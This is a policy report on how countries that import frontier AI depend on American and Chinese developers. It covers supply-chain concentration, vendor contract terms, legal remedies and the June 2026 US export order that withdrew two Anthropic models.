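# Countries that import frontier AI: their dependence and their influence over its governance

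## What importing countries depend on, and who controls it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies in the United States (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and China (including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) build nearly all of them. Other countries import the technology. A hospital in Spain that uses a frontier model either sends requests to computers that a foreign company controls or runs a copy that a foreign company has published. In both cases, people abroad decided how the model behaves and will decide whether the hospital gets the next one.

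A producing country hosts developers of frontier models, and in practice only two countries do. An importing country hosts none and gets its frontier AI from abroad. The term also covers jurisdictions that are not countries, such as the European Union. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes the same distinction between "producer states" and "dependent states", and notes that the dependence varies in degree.

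### Where the line runs

Most countries are easy to classify. The hard cases depend on how large a model must be to count and what it means to host a company.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. The threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates for both are below the threshold, so France and Canada count as importers. A single large training run could change a country's classification, but it would not end France's dependence. Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's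 chips and on Microsoft for money and customers, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the American think tank Brookings.

Britain is hard to classify for a different reason. DeepMind has its headquarters in London and does much of the research behind Google's Gemini models, so on a literal reading of the headquarters test Britain might count as a producer. But Google, a Californian company, owns DeepMind, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, lists DeepMind's work under Google. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes between where a supplier has its headquarters and where the activity takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain while Switzerland hosts one, and Vietnamese companies hold one while Vietnam hosts four. Neither a headquarters nor local activity by itself gives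 a government control. Britain can regulate what DeepMind does in London, but it cannot choose which customers Google serves or overrule an American order to stop serving them, so this report treats it as an importer.

The United Arab Emirates has its own family of models, Falcon, and has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski still class it as dependent. It relies on American chips, and it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

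### The layers of the supply chain

AI reaches its users through four layers. The bottom layer is chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The next layer is data centres, which wire thousands of these chips together and supply them with power and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 processors costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, according to estimates collected by Woodward and Rogoyski.

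A developer trains a model on those computers. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Applications are then built on the model. An insurer's claims tool or a ministry's translation service may carry a local brand but send every request to a foreign model.

Liu and Turobov use a finer map, with 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium and chip packaging, and compare it with 117 policy documents. A third of the elements appear in none of the documents. Governments tend to write about the finished model and the money, and to overlook materials and equipment in which some of them hold strong positions.

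Those positions matter because no country controls the whole supply chain. According to Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the United States with lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), wafers and high-bandwidth memory. Several of the chain's chokepoints, the parts that others need and few can provide, are in importing countries. Chatham House, the London think tank, concludes that full self-sufficiency is out of reach even for the United States and China.

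### Four ways to import a model

How much access to AI a country can lose depends more on how it gets a model than on which model it uses. There are four routes, and up to four parties might interrupt each one.

| Route | Developer | Cloud company | Producing government | Importing government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Can stop it at once | Can stop it for customers who buy through it | Can order the developer to stop | Can ban the service at home |
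| Foreign closed model in a domestic data centre | Can end the licence or the updates; can switch it off if it runs the system | Can stop it only if it runs the site | Can restrict the licence, updates and new chips | Can close or regulate the site |
| Downloaded open weights | Cannot recall the copy; can withhold the next model | Can stop it only if the copy runs on its computers | Cannot recall the copy; can restrict later releases and chips | Can stop it |
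| Vendor package sold as "sovereign" | Depends on the model inside | Can stop it if it operates the system | Can act through the vendor | Can stop it, within the contract |

Hosted access is the most common arrangement. The customer sends a request to computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company and receives only the answer, never the model's weights. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, developers released 45 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's model. Buying through a large cloud platform instead of from the developer adds no protection against an order addressed to the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 under an American export order, cloud customers lost them at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the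 platforms.

A developer can also install a closed model on machines inside the importing country. Data then stays within the border, and local courts have authority over the building and its staff. But the foreign company still owns the model, and can shut it down from abroad if it holds the encryption keys or manages the software remotely. If a local operator holds the keys and manages the software, the model keeps working after a cut-off, but it no longer improves and its chips wear out. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, argues more generally that such data centres move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

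The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it without permission. Nobody can take back a copy stored on a ministry's own disks. Access to future models is less certain, because a developer may keep its next model closed or its government may forbid the release. The US government may also act against other countries' models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July 2026 that it was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. They advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them, rather than count on a download site staying open. A ministry that runs its copy on rented foreign servers loses much of the advantage of having the weights.

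Finally, vendors sell complete packages labelled "sovereign". Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which CNAS lists at $3.54 billion, keeps government data in the emirate, but Oracle operates it on more than 4,000 Nvidia processors. In such cases, "sovereign" describes where the data is stored, and buyers still need to check whether the operator or chip supplier could end the service.

### How concentrated production is

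*Geopolitics of AI*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, has the newest figures on computing power. It estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. The American share is still rising, and reached 78 per cent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which uses the same data. China holds 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

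A higher figure of 90 per cent for the two countries together is still widely used, including by CNAS and by Woodward and Rogoyski. It comes from Epoch AI's estimate that, in May 2025, about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (groups of linked AI processors) was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. The 90 and 82 per cent estimates measure different things by different methods, so the difference between them does not mean that importing countries' share has grown.

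AI computing power is more concentrated by owner than by location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they run data centres in many importing countries. China is also a distant second in the largest data centres. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported three Chinese sites in Epoch's list of the sixty or so largest, which includes sites under construction.

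CNAS finds that American and Chinese companies developed "virtually all" of the models ranked highest on a public leaderboard in July 2026. The two countries also lead in notable models, a wider category that researchers select by hand. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Britain, France and Canada with one each. South Korea's science ministry has since cited revised totals of 59, 35 and eight for the top three. Brookings calls the Korean result striking given the money spent, but does not rate the Korean models as equal to the best American and Chinese ones.

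Private investment is the most lopsided measure. Stanford HAI reports that American AI companies took in $285.9 billion in 2025. Whittaker's *AI and the Economy*, summarising the same survey, puts China second with $12.4 billion and Britain third with $5.9 billion. The American share is about 83 per cent of the $344.7 billion world total quoted in Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*. The Chinese figure understates the country's effort because it leaves out much state funding, but no similar correction would close the gap for importing countries. Brookings expects five American companies to make over $700 billion of capital investments in 2026.

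### Who pays and who gains

Importers pay for AI through subscriptions, fees based on how much text a model processes, cloud rental and chips. Most of this money goes to the United States. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. A country without a chip industry would still spend much of the money abroad if it built its own frontier model, because it would have to import the processors, which Woodward and Rogoyski put at half to two-thirds of the development cost.

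If an insurer in Lisbon hands its claims work to a hosted model, it stops paying clerks and instead pays a fee to an American developer. The Portuguese state collected income tax and social contributions on the clerks' wages, whereas the developer hires engineers, rents computers and owes most of its taxes elsewhere. Portugal still benefits from the insurer's lower costs, which increase its taxable profit or reduce what its customers pay, and a local firm may earn a living installing the system. But if the clerks find no comparable work, Portugal is left with higher unemployment, while the AI industry that caused it is based abroad.

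Schwab and colleagues set out the argument of Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks countries without a frontier developer will generally absorb the disruption from AI and capture few of the gains. Schwab and colleagues describe the developers as companies that these states "cannot license or tax", which is a little too strong because many countries charge value-added tax on imported digital services. But these states cannot tax the developers' corporate profits or the founders' fortunes. For now, the profits from AI mostly go to sellers of chips and cloud services. Model developers still borrow far more than they earn, and they benefit their home country mainly through salaries, investment and rising share values.

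How much an importer gains or loses depends on what it does with the technology. A country whose manufacturers use cheap AI to export more could end up much better off, and refusing to import would leave its firms less productive than their competitors. The sellers also depend on the trade. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue from users abroad, which makes withdrawal expensive, though a government can order them to withdraw anyway.

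### Middle powers and smaller states

Importing countries differ greatly in what they can offer or threaten. A middle power is an importing country with enough wealth, industry or market size to bargain, such as Japan, France, India or Canada. Other writers define the group more broadly. Chatham House includes any country that cannot compete with the two leaders but aims to influence AI's development and governance. Schwab and colleagues look at a country's influence on how others deploy and regulate AI, so they include Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample. Low-income countries are therefore not necessarily passive. Still, South Korea or the EU could base a strategy on selling memory chips or closing a large market, and Nepal could not.

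CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) records that about 67 countries had at least one government-backed project for domestic AI by August 2026, with Cambodia, Ghana and Nepal among the newcomers. But the ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 per cent of the disclosed investment, and those totals include both money already spent and money only announced.

Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. Five were from Latin America and the other six were high-income countries, according to Schwab and colleagues. No African state took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

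### Degrees of standing

A seat in such a negotiation is one form of standing, meaning a recognised place in a decision. Standing has three degrees. Suppose a producing government is considering restricting a model that foreign hospitals rely on. At the lowest degree, the importing country is informed, so it can prepare but not object. At the next, it is consulted, so officials hear its case before they decide but can ignore it. At the highest, it has a vote or a remedy. A vote lets it block or alter the decision, while a remedy lets it go afterwards to a court or an arbitrator that can award compensation or restore the service. Votes and remedies share the highest degree because both bind the party that decides.

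Standing is different from bargaining power. A country whose factories make memory for American data centres has bargaining power with the US government even if no rule entitles it to be consulted. A small state may have a seat on an advisory council but nothing to bargain with. Standing is also specific to particular parties. A hospital may have a contractual remedy against its cloud company but none against the government that ordered the company to stop service.

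## What contracts and laws let an importing country demand

An importing country has almost no legal power to make a foreign AI supplier keep serving it. Once the US government forbids an American developer to serve foreigners, no standard contract or foreign court is likely to restore the service. The importing country's government can easily cancel a supplier's contract or ban its product under the law, but replacing what it has given up is difficult.

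### What the standard terms allow

Most customers buy hosted access on terms the vendor wrote. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as in force in November 2026, the company may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service, if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, or if a supplier, such as a cloud company, cuts Anthropic off. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but the notice need not come in advance, and the company accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

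The services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025 allows suspension on fewer grounds: a legal requirement, a breach by the customer or a security emergency. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker of online terms, quotes the same clauses on liability and trade compliance from the version dated January 2026. Google (2025) promises in its cloud terms to give 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service, unless it has to comply with a law, deal with a material security risk or avoid "a substantial economic or material technical burden". According to ConductAtlas, Google gave itself the right in September 2026 to end a contract immediately if it decides that a customer's breach cannot be cured.

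| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for suspension | Reasonable belief that the law prohibits the service | The law requires it | Reasonable belief that the law requires it |
| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts; may come afterwards | Reasonable efforts beforehand, unless urgent | Reasons on request, afterwards |
| Ending service when the customer is not at fault | 30 days' notice | Not normally during the agreed term | 12 months' notice, with exceptions |
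| Cap on liability | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months | Fees for the past 12 months (Mexican version) |
| Governing law | Irish for Europe, Californian elsewhere | Irish for Europe, Californian elsewhere | Varies by region |

OpenAI and Anthropic also keep lists of the countries they serve. OpenAI may update its list, and it may suspend a customer who offers the service in a country not on it. It makes customers "solely responsible" for complying with export control and sanctions laws when they use the service. A foreign ministry is poorly equipped to ensure compliance, because the developer knows far more about what the model can do and is the one that deals with the US Commerce Department.

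Some contracts apply local law, but that may not help a customer who wants the service restored. Under Google's *Regional Modifications*, Indian customers sue in New Delhi under Indian law. But they must sue Google's Indian reseller, and a separate affiliate provides the service, so a judgment for money would be the easiest to enforce. Local law also governs contracts with Google's Brazilian and Mexican companies, with arbitration in São Paulo or Mexico City, but the arbitrators can award only money. The same limit applies in the rest of Latin America, where California law governs and hearings take place in Santa Clara County.

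### An invented example: a health ministry loses its model

In an invented example, the health ministry of an EU country pays Anthropic €4 million a year, on standard terms, for a model that drafts discharge letters in 60 hospitals. One Friday night the US Commerce Department forbids Anthropic to serve foreign users, and the drafts stop arriving. The ministry then spends €9 million to switch to another developer's model and test it.

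The ministry's contract is with Anthropic's Irish company, under Irish law. A claim over the lack of warning would fail, because Anthropic can terminate immediately when it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. It has to give 30 days' notice only when it ends a contract for its own convenience. The suspension clause doesn't require advance notice either.

The lawyers could argue instead that Anthropic broke the contract by failing to supply the service. But Anthropic sells it "as available" and does not promise that it will be uninterrupted. A force majeure clause also excuses either side from failures caused by events beyond its reasonable control. The ministry might reply that the order was unlawful under American law, but this would not help much even if a US court later agreed, since Anthropic needed only a reasonable belief that night. An American hospital would have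 a better argument if it lost service at the same time because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, since the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans.

The claim for €9 million is weaker. Anthropic disclaims liability for suspensions, and the contract separately excludes the cost of substitute services, which is most of the ministry's loss. Even if an arbitrator set both clauses aside, the liability cap would limit the award to the previous year's fees of €4 million.

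The ministry mainly wants an order to restore the service. Under the contract, disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin after up to 45 days of negotiation, but either party can seek an injunction, so an Irish judge could hear the request quickly. However, the American parent controls the model, and anyone who wilfully breaks US export control law risks up to 20 years in prison. The EU's Rome I Regulation, which decides what law governs a contract, also lets a court give effect to a prohibition in the country where the contract has to be performed. If the model ran in Frankfurt rather than Virginia, the legal objection to an injunction would be weaker, but the parent would face the same penalties.

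The ministry can at least stop buying. Anthropic's customers may terminate at any time and pay for what they use, although separate terms govern credits bought in advance. Stopping could be expensive under OpenAI's terms. Their force majeure clause expressly covers "governmental action" and excuses OpenAI from supplying, but not the customer from paying, so the ministry might still owe the money if it had committed to a minimum spend. Its best way out would be a clause that lets a customer leave after an update that materially reduces the service. The ministry would have to act within five business days and persuade OpenAI, or an arbitrator, that a withdrawal ordered by a government counts as an "update".

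Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

### Better terms for large customers

Large buyers need not accept vendors' standard terms. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), a London law firm's commentary, draws on a Queen Mary University of London study of AI vendors' terms and concludes that most vendors leave the customer with the whole risk of a government order. In the firm's experience, vendors will negotiate if the deal is big or strategic enough. It suggests that customers ask for proper notice, a duty to try to overcome the disruption, and a prompt return of service when the law allows. They could also ask for a lower fee if the vendor falls back to a weaker model, or for the right to leave without penalty. The vendor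 could agree to find out whether its product needs an export permit and to get one if so. Bristows does not think it reasonable to ask a vendor to break the law, so none of these terms would keep the model running if a government ordered its suspension.

The US government has already obtained some better terms. In April 2026 the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, approved a version of OpenAI's agreement for government buyers. Under this version, OpenAI can't suspend the whole service over an ordinary breach by the customer, and any suspension may last only as long as reasonably necessary. OpenAI must refund unused fees if it discontinues something the government has paid for. During a dispute, it must keep working and follow the decisions of the contracting officer, who works for the government.

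A foreign health ministry could ask for most of these concessions, since neither a refund nor a narrower suspension clause depends on the customer being American. It would need to put them in the signed order form, which takes priority over the rest of OpenAI's standard agreement. It should also settle which document prevails, because OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override a customer's agreement if the two conflict. But even the US government's version lets OpenAI suspend the service when the law requires it.

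### Memoranda between developers and governments

Some governments that buy from AI developers have also signed memoranda of understanding with them. Britain signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 on using the company's models in public services, and one with OpenAI in July 2025 on possible investment in data centres and uses in fields such as justice and education. Both also provide for work with Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The memoranda are expressly voluntary and not legally binding, and neither obliges the company to supply a model.

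These documents may still be worth having, although they give a country no vote and no remedy. They give officials a named contact and a reason to expect a call before a major decision, so a country that would otherwise have no standing can be informed and perhaps consulted.

Making a memorandum binding would help the importing country if the developer lost interest in it or wanted to raise prices. It would help much less against an order from the US government, because a developer cannot promise how its government will behave. That promise would have to come from the government itself, and a later part of this report covers proposals for such access guarantees.

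### What the producing government can demand

The US government can exclude a developer from government business and can try to make it supply on the government's terms. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The designation followed Anthropic's attempt to keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026). OpenAI stepped in as a replacement within hours.

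Anthropic went to court, and a federal judge in California granted it a preliminary injunction, which protects a party while its case continues. In a parallel case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to put the Pentagon's designation on hold, so Anthropic had partial protection at best. Litigation was still under way in late June 2026, when the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) expected it to end in the late summer or autumn. Anthropic got hearings before two American courts within weeks of the designation, but a foreign customer has no comparable way to challenge an American decision to cut it off.

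The US government has also tried to settle the argument about permitted uses through its purchasing rules. HSF Kramer describes contract terms, still only proposed in June 2026, that would let federal agencies use any AI they buy for all "lawful government purposes", whatever limits the developer might prefer. A foreign government could put the same terms in its own tender, but a developer that disliked them could refuse the sale and lose little, whereas refusing the US government is riskier, as the Anthropic designation showed.

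The Defense Production Act backs these measures. This 1950 law lets the president allocate scarce materials and services and require companies to fill national defence orders before those of other customers. Pentagon officials threatened to use it against Anthropic during the dispute. Lawyers disagree about whether it could force a developer to change a model or drop its usage limits. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Its most straightforward use would be to divert computing capacity from commercial customers, including foreign ones. The Act also protects companies from damages claims for complying with it, so a foreign customer whose order was delayed as a result would probably lose a lawsuit in the United States.

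An importing government has similar powers within its own territory. It can requisition a data centre there, for example, though the building may not contain a model it can use.

### What domestic courts can do

The real case closest to that of the invented ministry involves ordinary office software. Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49 per cent. The EU imposed sanctions on it in July 2025, and Microsoft then cut off its email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to stop. Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff, and the case ended without a ruling on whether it had been entitled to suspend them.

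The Nayara case suggests that a local lawsuit can help when a vendor has a large business in the country and its own government has not ordered the cut-off. Microsoft could restore Nayara's service without breaking American law. A company under a US export order could not do the same, and the case sets no precedent for forcing it to. Because the court issued no judgment, it is also uncertain what part the lawsuit played in Microsoft's decision.

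A country can pass laws that give its courts more power. The EU has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Iran and Cuba. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to Telekom Deutschland, which had ended its telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of an Iranian bank. The court held that such a termination could be void, but that judges must weigh the harm to a company forced to keep the contract. The statute does not cover US export controls on AI. If the EU added them, Anthropic's Irish company would have to choose between European and American penalties. That might give it a reason to lobby Washington, but it still could not run the model without its parent company.

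Competition law might help if a vendor withheld a model for commercial reasons. European authorities can order a dominant company to supply a product, but they generally have to show that the product is indispensable, which is hard while several rival models are on sale. An importing country also cannot easily sue the US government, since states are generally immune from each other's courts when they exercise public powers.

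### Courts in the producing country and trade law

Foreign customers can try American courts instead. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian staff, has sued over the June 2026 order. Export cases are unusually hard to win because Congress has exempted decisions under the main export control statute from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger must argue that the government went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution, and foreign organisations operating abroad generally have no constitutional rights to assert. The developer is better placed to sue but may prefer not to. The firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic chose to work with the government in June, and suggests that others may get faster results the same way. That may be good advice for developers, but their foreign customers must then wait for the outcome of a negotiation they have no part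 in.

Trade law applies between governments, so the ministry would have to persuade its own state to bring a case. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) rules on goods broadly forbid export bans. But hosted AI is more naturally a service, and the WTO's treaty on services mostly protects foreign sellers who want to enter a market, so it offers little to foreign buyers whose supplier has withdrawn.

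If a government did find a rule to rely on, the United States could invoke the security exception, which lets a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each state alone decides when the exception applies. WTO panels have rejected this view since 2019, when one ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that it could examine whether an emergency existed. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked the members to hear any appeal since December 2019, so the rulings never took effect.

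Bilateral agreements can protect the importer even less. The US trade agreement with South Korea has a footnote requiring arbitrators to find that the security exception applies whenever a party invokes it. Even winning a case at the WTO would not restore the service, because the usual remedy is permission to retaliate with trade restrictions. Retaliation by a large market such as the EU could be a serious threat, but a small country would probably hurt itself more than it hurt the exporter.

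### Cancelling a vendor and being able to leave

Importing governments have much more power when they want to remove a vendor. They can cancel a purchase, though they may still owe a minimum payment, and they can ban a product from the whole country. Italy's data protection authority did so in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and reopened it about a month later, after changing its privacy notices and controls. A ban might conflict with the importing country's trade commitments, but the country could then invoke the same security exception that protects an American export order.

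Switching to another model takes longer than cancelling a contract. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guidance for affected companies, describes the work involved. A customer has to find every internal tool and automated process that uses the model, including those that reach it through another vendor's product or switch automatically to the newest version. It then has to check whether its own rules, its promises to clients and its sector's regulations allow the replacement. The invented ministry would have to test whether the new model omits a drug allergy from a discharge letter, and prompts that worked well with the old model may not work with the new one.

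The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, removes some of the commercial obstacles to switching cloud providers. Customers can be required to give no more than two months' notice before starting a move. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running until then, and customers get at least 30 days afterwards to retrieve their data. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

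The Act defines cloud services broadly and probably covers most hosted models, but it deals with planned departures. The same export order that would conflict with the contract would also conflict with the Act's duty to maintain service during a move, and a customer who has already lost access needs a working substitute that day. The Act does not entitle a customer to the model's weights either, so the ministry could take its letters and records but not the model that produced them.

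The vendors' terms also make it harder to build a domestic replacement. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services to train competing models. OpenAI forbids them to use its outputs to develop competing models, except to customise OpenAI's own models or to build in-house tools that sort or classify data. A ministry may own three years of discharge letters written by a foreign model and still breach the vendor's terms if it uses them to train a domestic competitor.

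### Armed forces that rely on a foreign supplier

A hospital that loses its AI model can go back to typing, with some disruption. An army has scarcely more legal protection than a hospital, and it may lose its model in the middle of an operation. Gupta cites the Ukrainian sea drones that lost their connection on the way to Russian ships in Crimea in 2022 because Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate the service there. Ukraine had no legal way to make him activate it. In 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request.

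The laws of war regulate how armies fight, and no treaty obliges an AI company to keep serving an army, to warn it before ending service, or to treat customers at war with each other alike. If both sides in a border war used the same cloud company, its managers could affect the outcome by deciding whom to serve.

Gupta also worries about a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a model or quietly replaces it with a weaker one. The terms offer little protection against this. OpenAI warrants that its services will conform to its published documentation, while Anthropic does not warrant that its outputs are accurate. An army would first have to use measurements taken during a war to prove that the supplier had degraded the service. Gupta gives no example of a supplier doing this, so for now it is only a risk to plan for.

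Military buyers also face restrictions that the health ministry does not. Google's cloud terms, for example, forbid customers to use the service for anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting weapons and related technical data. A foreign air force flying American jets would need a separate agreement before putting the jets' export-controlled maintenance manuals into a model on that service.

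Gupta proposes that military contracts should forbid suppliers from withdrawing on their own initiative during a conflict and require them to disclose material changes to a model. The ban on withdrawal would have covered the Starlink decision if Ukraine had held such a contract. It might also have covered Planet Labs, because a White House request is not a legal order. It would not override an export control order, for the same reasons the health ministry failed.

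A country that buys from the US government instead of a company can still be cut off. The standard terms for American foreign military sales let the US government cancel or suspend a sale in "unusual and compelling circumstances" if its national interest requires, until it has delivered the goods or performed the service. France kept the source code for the Rafale jets it sold to India, and Gupta reports that India needs French permission to integrate its own weapons. But India has the jets and can fly them without France's day-to-day approval. A hosted model is delivered continuously, so under terms like these the supplier would keep the right to suspend it for as long as the service ran.

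## The withdrawal of two Anthropic models from foreign users in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 a US export order forbade Anthropic to let any foreign national use its two newest models, and by that night nobody in the world could use them. The general-purpose model came back in under three weeks. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Since the order, the US government has had a say in when new American models are released and who gets them first.

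### The weeks before the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered Mythos only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme that later included partners outside the United States. OpenAI ran a similar programme. Each company chose the members of its own programme, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster CNBC.

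On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the president could not have imposed licensing without a statute anyway. Ten days later the Commerce Department relied on an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

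On 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for the Glasswing partners. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

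### Nineteen days without Fable

The dispute began when the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein gives both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) and calls the facts murky.

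The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It was an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic immediately needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even a foreign employee at its own offices in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

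Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). American customers lost access too, which gave people inside the United States a reason to object. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the administration that it had taken the best tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving its American customers, and the government would have faced less pressure at home to relent. Any developer that builds such checks now will make it easier for a future order to apply only to foreigners and to stay in force.

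On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored the model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still "coordinating" with the government over their access on the day the controls ended.

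The US lifted its restrictions on the models under conditions that Sobhan lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

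The danger is hard to judge from outside. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. He told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that makes such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic reports that researchers from the same centre tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. They may have reached that view only after 12 June, and Anthropic is an interested party. Anthropic also says that eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order withheld very little hacking ability from foreigners while depriving them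 of a great deal of ordinary use.

Fable had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn, so few customers can have built anything essential on it. The withdrawal showed how fast a government can remove a model worldwide, but it is much weaker evidence of how a country would cope with losing a model that its hospitals had used for a year.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

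BIS sends is-informed letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. To defend the letter in court, the government would have had to show that a model is a controlled technology and that using one remotely is an export. It would also have had to explain how a rule about military intelligence in a few countries could justify barring Canadians from using the models.

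Remote use is the hardest of these to fit into the regulations. They treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, and the model's weights and code never leave the computers that run it. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code changes hands. Companies have relied on them ever since, and all three were still on the bureau's website in late June, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already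 have it.

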